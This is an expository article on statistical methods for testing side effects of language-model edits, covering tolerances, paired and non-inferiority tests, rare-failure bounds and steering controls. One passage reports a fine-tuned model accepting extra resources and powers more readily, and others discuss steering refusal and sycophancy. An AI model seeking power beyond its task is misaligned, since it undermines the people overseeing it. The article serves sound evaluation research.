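*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin, or tolerance, as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The tester has to set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that the edit already meets. Bonás and colleagues used a margin of 7 points either way in one analysis of steered tool calls. They chose it after seeing the main results, so they label the analysis exploratory.

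*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing a margin on a practical requirement or a known noise floor, not on a round number. For side effects, the practical requirement should come first. A two-point loss on trivia may be tolerable, but a two-point rise in payments made without the user's permission is not, however noisy the test is.

The noise then determines how many questions the test needs. In the drift study, Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In one comparison, this was 3.2 points on the questions about resources and powers and 14.7 points on a set of 35 harmful requests. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 5-point change on harmful requests would take about 300 requests.

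Each behaviour needs its own tolerance, because an average can hide a serious loss. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and kept the rewrites that raised the average score. In 13 of 30 runs, the average rose while the system lost one category of task. This happened in none of 30 runs when the rule also compared every category with its starting score or its best score so far. Comparing each version only with the previous one gives much weaker protection, because ten edits that each stay within a 2-point tolerance can add up to a 20-point loss.

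### Choosing an edit and freezing it

Most editing methods have settings to choose, such as the layer or the strength. The best score is usually partly luck, so the chosen setting tends to score worse on new data. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring versions. When every choice between versions used the same 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than on 600 new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

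After choosing the settings, the tester should freeze the edit, prompts, decoding settings, judge and tolerances, then run the test on questions that were not used to choose the settings. If the edit fails and the tester adjusts it, the new version needs new questions. Otherwise, the test set gradually becomes another set for choosing settings.

The test should cover every mode that users can select. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. In the default mode, where the models reason before answering, the first model declined extra resources and powers 1.2 points less often than the second. That difference is within the noise, so the model would have passed a test of the default mode alone. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30.4 points.

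### Paired comparisons and confidence bounds

Because both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the unedited model gets right, $c$ the number that only the edited model gets right, and $N$ the total. The loss of accuracy and its standard error are

$$\hat\delta=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

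A paired test can detect much smaller losses because questions on which the models agree don't add to the error. When Kübler and colleagues stored Llama 3.1 8B's keys and values at lower precision, accuracy fell by 0.79 points with a standard error of 0.19. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.44 and a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

They test for a loss with a version of McNemar's test. If accuracy has not really changed, each changed answer is equally likely to have gone either way, so $b$ should behave like the number of heads in $b+c$ fair coin tosses. For the lower-precision model, the p-value was 0.000017, so the loss is almost certainly real, but it may still be small enough to accept. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the model fails if no loss is allowed and passes if the tolerance is 2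 points.

A more dangerous mistake is to pass an edit because the test found no significant difference. A test with ten questions will rarely find one, whatever the edit did. To pass, the edit needs an upper confidence bound on the loss that is below the tolerance. For a one-sided 95% bound, this means

$$\hat\delta+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<\text{tolerance}$$

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so six wordings of one question should not count as six questions. Kaplan therefore calculates the intervals by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings.

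Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. In another compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, 8.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Kübler and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model did not get worse. But 8.7% is well above the noise floor of 1.3% to 2.8%, so a tester who wants to know whether behaviour stayed the same should set a separate tolerance for changed answers.

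### Correcting for many tests

When a tester searches many behaviours for any sign of damage, Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes it stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure used in the open comparison of answers. With $m$ tests at the 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

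No correction is needed when an edit has to stay within *every* tolerance to pass. An edit that breaches one tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But good edits fail more often. A harmless edit with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Using more questions for each behaviour solves this, whereas loosening the tolerances would let more bad edits through.

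This protection covers one frozen edit. If a team tries ten bad edits in turn, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

### Rare failures

If a failure has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a clean result, which is roughly $3/n$. The corresponding limits after a few failures are:

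| Failures seen | Upper limit, 300 trials | Upper limit, 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

So 300 trials without a failure still allow a rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

It is even harder to show that an edit has *not* made a rare harm more common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers 520 prompts that produce no harmful reply. This result is only 1.3 times as likely at a true rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it would be only weak evidence against a doubling.

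The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a failure depends entirely on the prompt, 300 answers to ten prompts amount to ten trials.

Deliberate attempts to cause the harm can provide far more evidence per trial than ordinary prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm would be when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. A tester would first need to estimate the attack's success rates, perhaps by trying it on copies of the model with and without a planted harm.

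### A worked decision

Suppose a tester has tried the edit that moves the Louvre to London at several strengths, settled on the best one, and tested it on new questions. In this invented example, "broken" answers are those only the unedited model got right, and "fixed" answers are those only the edited model got right. The last three numerical columns are in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Questions | Broken | Fixed | Loss | Upper bound | Tolerance | Result |
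|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1,000 | 30 | 26 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | Pass |
| Locations of other buildings | 400 | 14 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5 | Pass |
| Other facts about the Louvre | 400 | 26 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 5 | Fail |

When the unedited model answered the general-knowledge questions again, 55 answers changed between right and wrong, so the 56 changes after the edit are about what noise would produce. The tester also ran 300 requests that might lead to a harmful reply, with a tolerance of 1%, and got no harmful replies. Another 300 requests asked for long answers, with a tolerance of 2% for answers that never end, and one answer never ended. The upper limits on these two rates are 0.99% and 1.6%, so the edit passes both tests.

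The edit as a whole fails because of the other facts about the Louvre. Their measured loss of 4.5 points is within the 5-point tolerance, but the true loss could plausibly be as high as 6.9, so the test doesn't establish whether the true loss is within the tolerance. An edit passes only if the test shows that it is, so an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

Asking more questions is unlikely to make this edit pass. If the loss stayed at 4.5 points, the tester would need about 9,000 questions about the Louvre to bring the upper bound below 5. It makes more sense to try a gentler edit and test it, again with new questions.

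The original edit would have passed under a single tolerance of 3 points for all 1,800 questions, because the overall loss is 1.6 points with an upper bound of 2.5.

### A full test of steering

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) followed almost all of this procedure. The study used contrastive activation addition (CAA) to steer four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

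Raj used two-answer questions, in which one answer showed the behaviour, to choose the layer. Raj then chose the strength that moved the behaviour most without exceeding a loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). The lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy had to be within the budget on all three. If no strength qualified, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if it still had the intended effect and all three benchmarks were within the budget.

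| Loss budget | Settings with some steering | Kept the intended effect | Stayed within the budget | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the data used for selection and by 0.124 on the new data. Passing the benchmarks again was harder than preserving this effect, especially with the tightest budget.

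The new tests had at most 1,500 questions per benchmark, too few for a 1-point tolerance, so the settings outside the 37.5% may not have done more than a point of damage. If steering changed 5% of the answers and did no harm overall, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. The setting would then stay within a 1-point budget on a single benchmark only about half the time, and it would have to do so on three. Raj acknowledges that the low figure may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds.

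The frozen settings also did damage that the budget didn't cover. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K's math word problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The three protected benchmarks are all multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires written working. Unlearning has also damaged written working without much effect on multiple-choice scores.

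Only 14 of the 56 GSM8K results were strong enough on their own to show a loss. This is weak evidence that the other 42 settings were harmless, because each test had just 64 questions. If a fifth of the answers changed, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so a test would usually miss a typical loss of 10 points. The average over all 56 results is more convincing, although they all use the same 64 questions.

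Finally, Raj collected written answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, again with the 3-point settings. A judge model that didn't know which answers came from steered models scored how strongly they showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

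Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination raised the hallucination score, though nobody checked the judge against human ratings. A developer who relied on the two-answer questions could have released an anti-hallucination vector that didn't reduce hallucination in written answers.

Each prompt and model had a set of three answers, one for each column of the table. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one answer was still going after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, including 7 of its 24 sets on refusal, where the unfinished answers came from steering away from refusing. Raj reports these failures but removed the 12 sets before judging, so the scores in the table leave out some of the worst answers. A release decision should count each unfinished answer as a failure.

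### Random directions with the same divergence

A steering vector may change a model's behaviour only because any large disturbance would. Researchers often check for this by comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length. But a model is more sensitive to some directions than others, so vectors of equal length can disturb its predictions by very different amounts.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, instead adjust the strength of each random direction until it causes the same KL divergence as the steering vector on unrelated prompts. If $v$ is the direction, $c$ its strength, $\kappa$ the divergence on those prompts and $s$ the score for the intended behaviour, then for small changes

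$$\kappa\approx\frac{c^2}{2}\,v^\top Fv$$

and the change in the behaviour score is roughly

$$\Delta s\approx (g\cdot v)\,\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top Fv}}$$

The matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions on the unrelated prompts are to changes in each direction, and $g$ is the gradient of $s$, the direction that raises the behaviour score fastest. In the first formula, doubling the strength quadruples the divergence. In the second, edits with the same divergence can have different effects on the behaviour score, because the effect also depends on how closely $v$ lines up with $g$. It can be positive, negative or zero.

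Raj also used this kind of control, with 20 random directions for each of the 109 different steering settings selected across the three budgets. The random directions disturbed predictions on 48 prompts about other behaviours about as much as the steering vector did, matching its average divergence to within 10%. CAA raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with an average of between 0.000 and 0.014 for the random directions, depending on the model.

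This is good evidence that the effect comes from the learned direction. But the match covers only the next token at one position, so it doesn't show that the random directions would disturb a whole answer as much as the learned one would.

### SteerCheck's mixed verdicts

Luo and colleagues preregistered their thresholds and sample sizes and kept a record of every failed run. Their main test applied a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and measured how much more the model favoured the intended answer over its alternative on 128 questions. Every direction had a divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats, measured over 16 tokens on neutral prompts.

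The test compared the vector with three groups of 320 directions. The first group was random. The second consisted of random combinations of the eight main directions in which the model's activations vary. The third used the same pairs of examples as the vector, but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. To pass, the vector had to beat all three groups at the 1% level after Holm's correction, both in its average effect and in its effect on one of the questions where it worked worst.

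| Control group | Had at least as large an average effect as the vector | Cosine similarity to the vector of 0.5 or more | Result for the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 0 of 320 | 0% | Pass |
| Main directions of variation | 0 of 320 | 7.8% | Pass |
| Swapped examples | 4 of 320 | 25.3% | Fail |

The vector therefore failed overall. It also failed the second requirement against every group, though Luo and colleagues don't know how often a genuinely specific vector would meet that requirement.

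Luo and colleagues mainly criticize the controls. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so beating random directions shows only that the vector works better than directions quite unlike it. Swapping the examples, which seems a stricter control, produces many vectors that point in much the same direction as the original. The four that beat the original were all among these, with cosine similarities to it above 0.80. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these similarities with the test result. They did this analysis after seeing the results, and it doesn't change the preregistered verdict.

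Other vectors and models gave mixed results. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen and DeepSeek, so passing is possible. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. On a new set of factual claims, vectors against sycophancy did not improve the accuracy of forced choices in Qwen, DeepSeek or Gemma.

The most useful test for finding side effects used 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. For both models and both scoring methods tested, steering raised the score for correcting users who were wrong. In three of the four combinations, it also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right by more than the permitted margin. Testing only the first kind of prompt would have shown the drop in sycophancy but missed the new tendency to contradict people.

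Written answers gave a different result again. According to three human raters, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no detectable loss when the user was right. Qwen improved by only 2 points, which could be chance. The researchers relied on the human ratings because an automatic judge didn't match them well enough to meet the preregistered standard. Almost all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so the results provide little evidence about long replies.

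### Equal divergence and different behaviour

Because Luo and colleagues gave all the directions nearly the same divergence, their results also show how much behaviour can vary when the KL divergence does not:

| Cosine similarity to the steering vector | Average effect on the score (logits) |
|---|---|
| −1 (the exact opposite) | −3.90 |
| About −0.5 | −0.70 |
| About 0 | 1.23 |
| About 0.3 | 3.07 |
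| About 0.7 | 3.84 |
| 1 (the vector itself) | 4.23 |

The vector and its opposite strongly affect sycophancy in opposite directions, but both have a divergence of about 0.1 nats on neutral prompts, so that measure can't distinguish them. Some directions in between hardly affect sycophancy. The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact figures may differ elsewhere, but the formula above predicts the same kind of variation for any small steering change.

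*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also compares directions at a fixed divergence on neutral text, but warns that equal divergence doesn't necessarily mean equal disruption on particular tasks. A KL limit therefore can't replace the tolerances for individual behaviours, because a setting that meets the limit may still deserve to fail.
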